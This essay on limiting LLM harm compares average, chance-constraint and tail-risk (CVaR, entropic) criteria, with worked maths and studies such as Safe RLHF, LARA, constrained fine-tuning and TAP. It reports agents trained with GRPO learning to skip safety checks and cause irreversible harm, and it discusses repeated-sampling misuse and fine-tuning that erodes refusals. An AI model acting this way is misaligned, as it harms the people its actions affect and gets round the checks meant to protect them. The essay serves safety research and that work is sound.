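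The economist John Harsanyi made the general case for averages in 1975, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is the worst-case criterion applied to benefits instead of harms. Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who can keep a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. Under maximin, the person should keep the tedious job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. Nobody should ever cross a street either, because a car might hit them. Harsanyi proposed weighting each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest expected value.

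Rawls had said that he meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices. The flight example is therefore a weak objection to his theory of justice, but a good objection to maximin as a general decision rule, which is how a developer would use it.

Harsanyi's criticism mostly doesn't apply to chance constraints, because someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death can board the plane. But chance constraints still impose a sharp cutoff. If δ is one in a million, they rule out a system that fails 1.1 times in a million, however useful, and allow a nearly useless one that fails 0.9 times in a million. A fixed budget on average harm is just as rigid. Harsanyi's argument supports weighing harm against benefit with no fixed limit, and a budget on average harm is only a step toward that.

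### What an average can hide

The argument from large numbers assumes that failures are independent. One service might have 1,000 failures every day, while another has none for 999 days and a million on the next, when a working jailbreak spreads. Both average 1,000 failures a day and fail in one in a million replies, but the second could overwhelm the people who have to deal with the consequences. Neither a limit on the average nor one on the frequency of bad replies would distinguish the two services. A limit on the frequency of days with more than 10,000 failures would, and so would a harm score that covered a whole day and rose faster than in proportion to the number of failures.

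Irreversible harms are harder to average, because later help does not make up for a death the way a good answer tomorrow can make up for a useless one today. An average can account for such a harm by giving it a very high score, but the mean then depends largely on two guesses, one about the score and one about the probability. For example, a harm with a score of 10 million adds 0.01 to the mean if its probability is one in a billion and 0.1 if it is one in 100 million, and an ordinary test cannot distinguish those probabilities. A separate limit on the harm's frequency still requires an estimate of its probability, but not a score. It also prevents a developer from accepting more of the irreversible harm in exchange for more everyday help.

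An average can also hide unequal risks. Suppose that 10% of users write in a language that the safety filter handles badly, and that 1% of the replies they receive are harmful, compared with 0.01% for everyone else. The overall rate is about 0.11%, which would satisfy a limit of 0.2% even though one group faces a hundred times the risk of the other. Harsanyi defended averaging by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. That person might accept the overall rate. But the users who write in the badly handled language have no such chance, and some victims, such as a person whose home address a reply reveals, may never use the service. A pooled limit on frequency has the same problem, and setting a separate limit for each group would fix both.

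### Weighing and prohibition in developers' rules

A model usually can't tell who is asking, so how it answers a prompt is in effect a policy for everyone who sends it. If 1,000 people ask which cleaning products release toxic gas when mixed, perhaps 999 want to avoid an accident and one wants to cause harm. If the answer is worth 1 unit to each of the 999, and the harm it enables is 100 units because the information is easy to find elsewhere, answering does 899 units more good than harm. If the same 1,000 people ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and the possible harm is a million units, answering does far more harm than good.

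In the pathogen case, the answer is the same whether the right figure for harm is a hundred thousand or a billion, so a flat prohibition saves the model from having to calculate it. The prohibition also holds up better when a user invents a good reason for asking, since the model doesn't recalculate the harm in response. For the cleaning products, the decision does depend on the numbers, and a flat prohibition would mean refusing 999 people to slow down one.

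OpenAI's rules combine the two approaches. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a revision of the document that describes how the company's models should behave. One of the document's five underlying values is harm minimisation, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the revision left the "red-line principles" unchanged. These are the company's commitments on human safety and human rights, and some of them concern how OpenAI deploys its models rather than what a particular reply may contain.

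An earlier version of the Spec, from February 2025, prohibited some content more strictly than other content. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model could not produce sexual content involving minors, even by transforming text the user had supplied. It could transform user-supplied text containing hazardous information or sensitive personal data, but could not produce new material of either kind.

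OpenAI also argues in *our approach to the model spec* that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would make the company a judge of morality at a very broad level. This is a serious problem for the expected-risk criterion, because whoever sets the harm scores decides for every user how much an insult counts relative to a privacy breach. Fixed rules reduce that power, though someone still has to write them.

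Anthropic relies more on judgement. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its decision to base Claude's constitution, a 20,000-word document used in training, on virtue ethics and practical judgement rather than rigid rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also contains prohibitions that apply to every user and purpose, and extra requirements for high-risk uses. The policy binds users rather than the model, and Anthropic enforces it by monitoring use, blocking some outputs and suspending accounts.

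Unless an exact filter enforces it, a written prohibition is in practice a chance constraint (a limit on the probability of a violation), and the developer has to decide how low to set that limit.

### Training and decoding with an average limit

The standard way to train a model on an average limit dates from *Safe RLHF* (2023). In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards replies with high predicted reward. Safe RLHF adds a cost model that learns from separate judgements of harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the resulting problem as

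maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where r is the reward for helpfulness and c the cost. The training algorithm turns the limit into a price λ and maximises E[r − λ(c − d)]. It alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. When a moving average of recent costs is above d, the price rises and harmful replies become more expensive. When the average is below d, the price falls. A further penalty keeps the model close to the one it started from, so that it doesn't lose its fluency.

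Unlike the harm score C, the cost in Safe RLHF can be negative. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the cost model learns from labels of +1 for unsafe replies and −1 for safe ones, which push its scores above or below zero. Very safe replies can therefore offset harmful ones. If nine replies have a cost of −1 each and the tenth has a cost of 8, the mean is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero although one reply in ten is badly harmful. Markov's inequality does not apply here because it requires nonnegative scores. Counting every negative cost as zero would remove the offset.

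Safe RLHF lowered harm as measured by its cost model. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of safety judgements, shows that the whole distribution of costs on attack prompts shifted down after Alpaca-7B went through this training. Even with such a shift, a few replies could still be as bad as before.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the same average limit without retraining the model. Their method, LARA, finds one price λ from a small set of prompts and then favours replies with a high value of r − λc. In theory, the best distribution that stays close to the original model is

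P_λ(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/β)

where β sets how strongly the method holds to the original model. The average cost never rises as λ grows, so a simple search finds the lowest price that meets the budget.

For example, suppose a model writes one of two replies with equal probability, and β is 1. The harmful reply has reward 2 and cost 3, and the other has reward 1 and cost 0. With λ = 0, the probability of the harmful reply rises to 73%, and the average cost is 2.2. Lowering the average cost to 0.5 requires a λ of about 0.87, which leaves the harmful reply with a probability of one in six. A higher λ would make the harmful reply rarer, but no finite λ would eliminate it.

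The formula applies to whole replies. Chittepu and colleagues approximate it by sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest value of r − λc. Applying the penalty weight λ token by token is only a heuristic, because an exact version would have to account for every possible continuation. In tests on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the calibrated λ met the limit on average harm. Lower values exceeded the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Their method avoids retraining, but Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods they compared.

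The results depended a good deal on the choice of judge. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward and cost models as the judge of Llama's replies, its ratings barely changed whether the penalty for harm was zero, the calibrated value or much higher. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but another possibility is that the penalty mostly removed features that the cost model rates as harmful and other judges do not.

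LARA also applies the same penalty on harm to every prompt. Average harm can stay within the limit while one type of request produces much more harm, and the average may exceed the limit if users' prompts differ from those in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest a higher penalty as a precaution against this, but do not prove that it is enough. Chittepu earlier led the work on HC-RLHF, a version of Safe RLHF that replaces the plain average limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.

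### Limiting the share of examples that get worse

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own data. This can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless, and more so if someone has slipped harmful examples into them. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose limiting how many safety examples get worse, instead of limiting the average loss. Each example is a prompt with a safe reply, and the loss is

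Δ = log P(safe reply, before fine-tuning) − log P(safe reply, after fine-tuning)

The chance constraint allows Δ to exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the examples. At Δ = 0.1, the safe reply has become 9.5% less likely.

Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a limit on average loss can still allow frequent failures. If the limit is μ and an example fails when its loss exceeds a higher threshold τ, any share of the examples smaller than μ/τ can fail by a small margin without pushing the average above μ, as long as the other examples have zero loss. With μ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, nearly 10% of the examples can fail.

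By Markov's inequality, 10% is also the largest share of examples that can fail. The proof therefore shows that Markov's bound is the best possible, and a limit on the mean still limits the frequency of failures. A developer who wants at most 5% of examples to lose more than 0.1 can set the average limit to μ = 0.005. A limit on the ordinary mean of Δ is much weaker, because improvements, which have negative Δ, offset losses. If 90% of the examples improve by 0.1 and 10% get worse by 0.9, the mean is zero.

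A count of violations is hard to use in training. Small changes to the model usually leave it the same, so it has no useful gradient, the slope that training follows. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a quantity that is never lower and changes gradually:

g = average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) − α

Here β sets the steepness of the ramp and α is the permitted share of violations. An example exactly at the threshold counts as 1, a worse one counts as more than 1, and one well below the threshold counts as 0. If g is at most zero, the true share of violations is at most α. An exponential curve would also work and would connect the method to entropic risk, a measure of tail risk.

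Their settings are τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. With these numbers, 1 + β(Δ − τ) simplifies to 10Δ, and the constraint becomes

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This rule limits average loss, and improvements on some examples don't offset losses on others. The limit is 0.005, the same one that Markov's inequality gives for keeping at most 5% of examples over the threshold of 0.1. The rule is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If every example lost 0.006, the model would break the rule even though no example came near the threshold. It would also break the rule if one example in 100 lost 0.6 and the others lost nothing, although only 1% of examples would be over the threshold.

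To enforce the constraint, they correct each training step. The ordinary step d₀ goes in the direction that most quickly reduces error on the new task. The corrected step is

d = d₀ − λ·∇g, with λ = max(0, (∇g·d₀ + κ·g)/‖∇g‖²)

∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest, and κ controls how quickly the model may approach the limit. If the ordinary step keeps enough distance from the limit, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. If the model is at the limit (g = 0), the correction removes the part of the step that would increase g. For example, if the ordinary step is (3, 4) and g rises only with the first coordinate, the corrected step is (0, 4). The method adapts barrier functions from control engineering to the model's weights. The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but training estimates both from ten examples at a time, so violations can still occur.

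Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models. They first trained each one on 5,000 safe replies, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The fine-tuning tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A classifier then judged the models' replies to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives averages over three runs.

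| Model and task | Harmful replies before | After plain fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Task accuracy, plain | Task accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
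| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

In all nine cases, the constrained model's rate of harmful replies ended within about one percentage point of where it started, while plain fine-tuning made the model clearly more harmful. The constrained models lost little accuracy on the two classification tasks, but on mathematics, Qwen-3.5-4B lost more than half of the accuracy that plain fine-tuning achieved. Some rival methods produced fewer harmful replies, such as 50.1% against the constrained model's 54.8% for Qwen-3.5-9B on mathematics, but usually had lower accuracy on the task.

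The starting points were poor. Nearly four in five of Llama's replies to harmful prompts were already harmful, up from 55.3% before the preliminary safety training. A limit on how much worse a model can get preserves whatever safety it already had, which here was very little.

The 5% is a share of safety examples, not of random draws, so it does not limit the probability of a harmful reply to any prompt. The method also measures how much likelihood particular safe replies lose, not harm. If the probability of a refusal falls from 90% to 82%, Δ is 0.093 and the example passes, but the lost eight percentage points could all have gone to harmful replies.

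Another of Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments shows that harmful answers can become more frequent even when fine-tuning constrains the likelihood of safe replies. They started from a version of Qwen-3.5-4B with better safety training, which gave harmful answers to 20.4% of harmful prompts. After constrained fine-tuning on film reviews, it did so for 37.8%. They acknowledge that the likelihood of the safe replies evidently did not capture all of the model's extra safety, and suggest that a safer starting model may need a tighter threshold.

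The permitted share of violations, α, also had little effect on measured harm. Raising α from 1% to 20% on one task changed the share of harmful replies from 31.3% to 31.4%, so a developer could not use α to choose a level of harm. None of the rival methods imposed a plain limit on the average positive loss, so the experiments are good evidence for correcting the training step, but not for preferring a frequency limit to an average one.

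### Choosing the unit

A limit on frequency needs a unit, and the choice can change its strictness by a factor of hundreds. Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of 1,000-token replies to contain a harmful token, but can control only one token at a time. Dividing the 1% equally, as control engineers do with the steps of a run, gives each token 0.001%. This keeps the whole reply within 1% by the union bound, since the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

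P(any failure in 1,000 tokens) ≤ P(failure at token 1) + … + P(failure at token 1,000)

The bound holds however the failures depend on one another. If they are independent, the equal division is only slightly conservative, because the chance of at least one failure in the reply is 0.995%.

But harmful text usually comes in long stretches. Suppose that 99% of 1,000-token replies contain no harmful tokens, and the other 1% each contain a harmful passage of 200 tokens. This meets the 1% limit on harmful replies exactly. But the average token is harmful with probability 1% × 200/1,000, or 0.2%, which is 200 times the per-token limit of 0.001%. A developer who enforced the per-token limit would have to make harmful replies 200 times rarer than intended, and would probably lose harmless replies too.

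Counting only the first harmful token in each reply avoids this waste. A reply can have only one first harmful token, so the probabilities that it is token 1, token 2 and so on add up to exactly the probability that the reply is harmful. The developer can then divide the 1% among the positions, giving more to those where replies tend to become harmful. The other 199 tokens of a harmful passage use up none of the 1%.

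## Do tail-risk measures offer a middle course?

A limit on the average harm of the worst replies lies between a limit on the mean and a limit on the worst case. It takes severity into account and distinguishes a model that fails half the time from one that fails once in a trillion draws. A developer can also set it according to how often a user may try again. But training and testing then depend on a small number of extreme replies, which are hard to collect and score.

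### A formula for the tail average

Working out CVaR, the average harm score of the worst fraction α of replies, takes two steps: find the score that cuts off the tail, then average everything beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, combined the two steps into one minimisation, which they used to choose investment portfolios. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) gives the formula for costs. With harm scores as the costs, it is

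CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α)·E[max(C − t, 0)] }

The number t is a trial cutoff. Replies that score t or less add nothing to the average, and any excess above t is multiplied by 1/α. In the earlier example, replies score 0, 1 or 100 with probabilities of 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. With α = 1%, t = 0 gives 100 × 0.11 = 11, t = 1 gives 1 + 100 × 0.001 × 99 = 10.9, and t = 2 gives 11.8. The minimum is 10.9, at t = 1. The smallest t that reaches the minimum is always the actual cutoff, which finance calls the value at risk.

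Every t gives an upper bound on the CVaR, so a developer who tries only t = 0 knows that it is at most 11. For a given t, the expression is an ordinary average, so the developer can estimate it from samples during training while adjusting t and the model together. Entesari and Fazlyab's fine-tuning constraint is this formula with t fixed at zero, so it also keeps the average loss of the worst 5% of examples at or below 0.1.

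### What a chance constraint leaves out

A chance constraint ignores how far a reply goes beyond the threshold, so a model can meet it without improving its worst replies. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies score 11 and another 1% score 1,000, and that at most 1% may score above 10. Training can meet the limit by lowering the 11s to 10 and leaving the catastrophic replies at 1,000. The CVaR at α = 1% stays at 1,000, because the worst 1% of replies hasn't changed.

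Keeping CVaR at or below τ also enforces the matching chance constraint, because it keeps P(C > τ) below α. If a share α or more of the replies scored above τ, the worst fraction α would all score above τ, and their average, which is the CVaR, would exceed τ.

The reverse doesn't hold. In the 0/1/100 example, only 0.1% of replies score above 1, which easily meets a 1% limit, but the CVaR at 1% is 10.9. A developer who only cares about the frequency of failures, but uses CVaR to control it, will be more conservative than necessary.

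CVaR is also better suited to systems with several parts. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* describes it as coherent, which means among other things that the CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. Suppose an answer has two independent parts, each with a harm score of 100 with probability 0.9% and 0 otherwise. Each part meets a 1% limit on the probability of any harm, but the whole answer exceeds the limit because it does harm 1.8% of the time. The CVaR at 1% is 90 for each part and 100.8 for the whole, which is below the sum of 180.

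### The opponent behind CVaR

CVaR has a second description, which mathematicians call its dual, as the result of a game. An opponent replaces the model's distribution P with another distribution Q, but may multiply no reply's probability by more than 1/α. CVaR is the highest average harm that the opponent can cause:

CVaR = max over Q of Σ Q(y)·C(y), where Q(y) ≤ P(y)/α for every reply y

The minimisation formula shows why. For any cutoff t and any permitted Q,

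Σ Q(y)·C(y) ≤ t + Σ Q(y)·max(C(y) − t, 0) ≤ t + (1/α)·Σ P(y)·max(C(y) − t, 0)

The first step holds because no score exceeds t by more than max(C − t, 0), and the second holds because of the limit on Q. The t that minimizes the right-hand side makes it equal to the CVaR, so no opponent can raise the average score above the CVaR. An opponent can reach the CVaR by raising the probability of the worst reply as far as the rule allows, then that of the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the severe reply goes from 0.1% to 10%, the mild one takes the remaining 90%, and the average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9.

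At α = 1 the opponent can't raise any probability, so it can't lower any either, and CVaR equals the mean. As α shrinks, the opponent can raise probabilities by more. Once α is no larger than the probability of the worst reply, the opponent can put all the probability on that reply, and CVaR equals the maximum. This maximum is taken only over the support, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

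For any fixed α, though, CVaR avoids the problem that full-support sampling causes for the minimax criterion. If a model writes the worst possible reply once in a trillion draws and is otherwise harmless, its CVaR at 1% is one ten-billionth of the maximum, whereas a model that writes the same reply half the time has a CVaR equal to the maximum.

The game also shows how well a limit on the mean controls the tail. If no score is negative, multiplying probabilities by at most 1/α multiplies the mean by at most 1/α, so keeping the mean within a budget d keeps CVaR within d/α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses this bound to argue for limiting CVaR directly, since at α = 1% the tail average could be a hundred times the budget. In the worked example, the CVaR of 10.9 is close to a hundred times the mean of 0.11, because nearly all of the harm lies in the worst 1% of replies.

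### Matching α to the number of attempts

Suppose a user sends a prompt N times and keeps the reply with the highest harm score. A reply y can be the one they keep only if it comes up at least once, and the probability of that is at most N·P(y). Picking the worst of N draws therefore multiplies no reply's probability by more than N, which is what the opponent may do at α = 1/N. It follows that

E[highest harm score in N draws] ≤ CVaR at α = 1/N

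The bound holds even if the draws are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. It also holds however the user chooses among the replies, so it covers someone who keeps the most usable reply instead of the one a judge scores highest. If the user changes the prompt between attempts, the same argument applies to the average of the distributions they draw from.

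The table checks the bound on the 0/1/100 example, with independent draws.

| Attempts N | α = 1/N | CVaR | Expected worst score in N draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 400 | 0.25% | 40.6 | 33.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 63.6 |

For independent draws and scores that are never negative, the expected worst score is at least 63% of the CVaR. If a share s of replies scores above some threshold, the chance that at least one of N draws does so is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, which is at least 63% of N·s or 1, whichever is smaller. Summing this chance over all thresholds gives the expected worst score, and summing the smaller of N·s and 1 gives the CVaR. The last row of the table is close to the 63% limit. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly compares the expected lowest of n reward draws with the average of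 the lowest 1/n of rewards.

A different weighting of the harm scores gives the expected worst score exactly. CVaR weights all replies in the tail equally and ignores the rest, whereas a spectral risk measure can weight every quantile, as long as worse replies never get less weight than milder ones. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train models with several such weightings, including the power weighting (1 + λ)·u^λ, where u runs from 0 for the mildest reply to 1 for the worst. They treat λ as a general setting for risk aversion, but with λ = N − 1, the weighted average is the expected worst score in N independent draws.

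The number of attempts a user can make gives a developer a concrete reason to choose one α over another. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* reports that other fields have no accepted procedure for making this choice. Regulators sometimes fix the value, and energy planners commonly try several between 0.1 and 0.01. A chatbot provider that stops a user after 400 attempts at misuse could set α = 1/400. Without a limit on attempts, α has to go to zero, and the measure becomes the worst case again.

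The bound is on an expected score, so it doesn't rule out a success. If CVaR at α = 1/N is held to τ, the chance that at least one of N replies exceeds τ could still be around 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a smaller tail fraction, α = 0.01/N.

Someone who asks a hundred ordinary questions uses all the answers, not just the worst one, so the mean is the better guide for them. A service could reasonably limit the mean for accidents and a CVaR with small α for misuse.

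### Entropic risk

Entropic risk gives the opponent a price instead of a cap. It is

R = (1/η)·log E[exp(η·C)]

where η is a positive number that sets the aversion to risk. The exponential makes high scores count for far more than their share. The corresponding game is

R = max over Q of { Σ Q(y)·C(y) − (1/η)·KL(Q‖P) }

The opponent may choose any distribution over the support but pays 1/η for each unit of KL, the measure of distance between distributions that also appeared in the analysis of rejection sampling. To see that the two expressions agree, let Q* be the distribution proportional to P(y)·exp(η·C(y)). Writing out the logarithms gives

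Σ Q(y)·C(y) − (1/η)·KL(Q‖P) = R − (1/η)·KL(Q‖Q*)

KL is never negative, so the opponent does best by choosing Q*, which gives R. As η goes to zero, the penalty for changing the distribution becomes prohibitive and R approaches the mean. As η grows, the penalty vanishes and R approaches the maximum over the support.

Penalizing distance works much like limiting it. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) describes earlier work on contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching examples from mismatched ones. In that work, a temperature setting controls the size of the set of distributions the adversary can choose from.

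Entropic risk is much more sensitive than CVaR to its setting and to the harm scale. In the worked example, it is 0.18 at η = 0.01, 2.8 at η = 0.05 and 31.4 at η = 0.1. At η = 0.1, the opponent raises the probability of the severe reply from 0.1% to 96%. If the judge scores that reply 50 instead of 100, the CVaR at 1% falls from 10.9 to 5.9, but the entropic risk at η = 0.1 falls from 31.4 to 1.4. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change how CVaR ranks two systems, but it can change the entropic ranking unless the developer also divides η by ten. A developer who isn't sure whether a harm should score 50 or 100 is better off with CVaR.

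If the judge answers only yes or no, neither measure adds much to the probability of harm. Let p be the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt. CVaR is then p/α, capped at 1, and entropic risk is (1/η)·log(1 + p·(exp(η) − 1)), as *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) derives for rewards of 0 or 1. For fixed α and η, both depend only on p. The entropic opponent multiplies the odds of harm by exp(η), whatever the harm is. CVaR can even lose information, because at α = 1% it is 1 both for a model that fails 2% of the time and for one that always fails.

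### Training on the worst replies

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applies CVaR to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training starts with every completion in a batch, so that the model also learns from good ones, then gradually drops those with the highest rewards until only the worst fraction α remains.

They tested risk-averse training on small, old models, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and partly toxic comments without toxicity. On the most negative review prompts, GPT-2 had a sentiment score of −2.61. Ordinary training raised it to −1.16 and risk-averse training to −0.44, although the scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. On the larger GPT-J, the score was −1.51 with ordinary training and −1.11 with risk-averse training, from a single run. The text became slightly less fluent. Perplexity,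 which measures how badly a model predicts a sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on GPT-2. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 improved the sentiment score but raised perplexity further.

These results reflect the model's behavior on hard prompts more than its unlucky draws. Each batch mixes prompts, so its worst completions come largely from the most negative prompts, and Chaudhary and colleagues report averages over the worst prompts. A model could do well on this test and still write something terrible once in a thousand draws from a harmless prompt.

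*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026) instead takes the CVaR of the replies to each prompt separately, as a limit on redraws requires. It uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with a small network that predicts the cutoff t from the prompt and α. One model serves every risk level, because another small network turns the chosen α into a blend of five sets of adjustments to the model's weights. This adds about 1% to the parameter count.

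The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a tiny model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives its scores at two values of α not used in training. Higher scores are better. The safety score is the negative of a harm cost, and the review score is the probability of positive sentiment.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
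| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| α chosen at run time | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training for nearly the whole distribution produced a much worse tail on both tasks. On the reviews, the cautious model's average quality seems lower, but scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.89 may be chance. On the safety task, the cautious model was better at both levels, but this doesn't show that caution has no downside, because the score measures only harm and a model could raise it by saying less.

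The smallest α used in training was 0.1, which corresponds to ten attempts. Protecting against a user who makes a thousand attempts requires an α a hundred times smaller.

Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to compare tail weightings with an ordinary limit on mean cost. Their cost model judged 55% of replies safe before safety training, 93% under the mean limit and 97% with the CVaR weighting. As the theory predicts, the CVaR-trained model had a lower average cost in the tail than the mean-limited model but a higher average cost overall. A reward model also rated the CVaR-trained model's replies as less helpful.

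### Looking for rare failures on purpose

At α = 1%, 99 of every 100 sampled replies fall outside the tail and provide no training signal about it. Standard training has a similar problem, because a model produces fewer bad replies to learn from as it improves. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this by training a second model to write the first model's worst replies. They then train the first model to directly lower the probability of those replies, while an ordinary reward term maintains average quality.

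The second model's target distribution is proportional to P(y)·exp(−β·r(y)), where r is the reward and β sets the emphasis on bad replies. If low reward means high harm, this is the distribution that the entropic opponent would choose, and the developer can use the second model to draw approximate samples from it.

Zhao and colleagues first used a case small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model generates two tokens after "This man is a" and a list of words is forbidden. Standard methods quickly reduced the total probability of a forbidden word and then stalled. The new method kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost no difference in average reward.

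They then trained SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, and counted a reply as bad if its reward was below −5 or −7, respectively. All methods could draw the same number of samples, but the new method used half of them for the second model and so made only half as many updates to the main one. It still gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad replies, at least where that frequency was low. It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, though that test covered only ten prompts.

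The advantage depends on the main model having little left to gain from ordinary training. When it was still improving, methods that used all their samples on it did better. The second model is itself a hazard because it learns to produce harmful text. Zhao and colleagues warn about what could happen if someone stole or released a capable one.

### Agents that skip the check

Tail measures may matter more for agents, because their mistakes take effect immediately. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,295 simulated business tasks in which the requests are harmless but about 12% of runs contain a hidden hazard. An agent that checks first takes a small loss every time, while one that acts directly usually succeeds but sometimes causes irreversible damage.

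The standard training method, GRPO, makes several attempts at each task and standardises each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's spread. TAP adds an entropic weighting to these standardised rewards. In a group of eight attempts with one failure and seven equal successes, the failure gets about 98% of the weight under TAP's setting, instead of 12.5%. The table shows how often each agent caused harm when the hazard was present.

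| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Untrained, with an instruction to check | 85.5% | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, penalties eight times larger | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Entropic weighting of raw rewards | 71.9% | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

All three agents learned to skip the check under GRPO. TAP made them safer than they were before training, and they still completed at least 94% of the tasks that had no hazard. But even after TAP, they caused harm in more than half of the hazardous runs, and for OLMo-3-7B a plain instruction to check worked slightly better.

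GRPO's standardisation is partly responsible for the problem that Dong and colleagues blame on the mean reward. If a check lowers the reward by 1 and a hazard occurs in 10% of runs, checking gives the higher mean reward when the damage lowers the reward by more than 10. Standardisation removes the size of the damage, so the failure in the group of eight gets a standardised score of −√7, or about −2.6, whether the damage is 10 or 1,000.

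TAP also standardises, because the entropic weighting would otherwise weaken as the agent's attempts become more alike. Standardising loses the same information about severity. If every attempt in a group is safe but one is merely slow, the slow one gets the same 98% of the weight that a catastrophe would. TAP is therefore good evidence for training on the worst attempts, but it doesn't minimise the entropic risk of any fixed harm score.

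### Measuring a tail with few samples and a fallible judge

The shortage of tail samples affects testing as much as training. In the 0/1/100 example, a test of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing no severe reply. In that case, the tester would estimate the CVaR at no more than 1, when the true figure is 10.9.

A cautious tester can use an upper confidence bound on CVaR, such as the one in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025), which assumes only that draws are independent and the scale has a known maximum. At 95% confidence, the bound equals that maximum until the number of draws exceeds ln(20)/(2α²), which is about 15,000 for α = 1% and 1.5 million for α = 0.1%. With 100,000 draws that matched the example's probabilities exactly, the bound would be 49, four and a half times the true CVaR.

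Predicting the distribution of harm instead of sampling it doesn't remove the difficulty. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that a typical error in the predicted quantiles can produce a CVaR error 1/√α times as large, or ten times as large at α = 1%.

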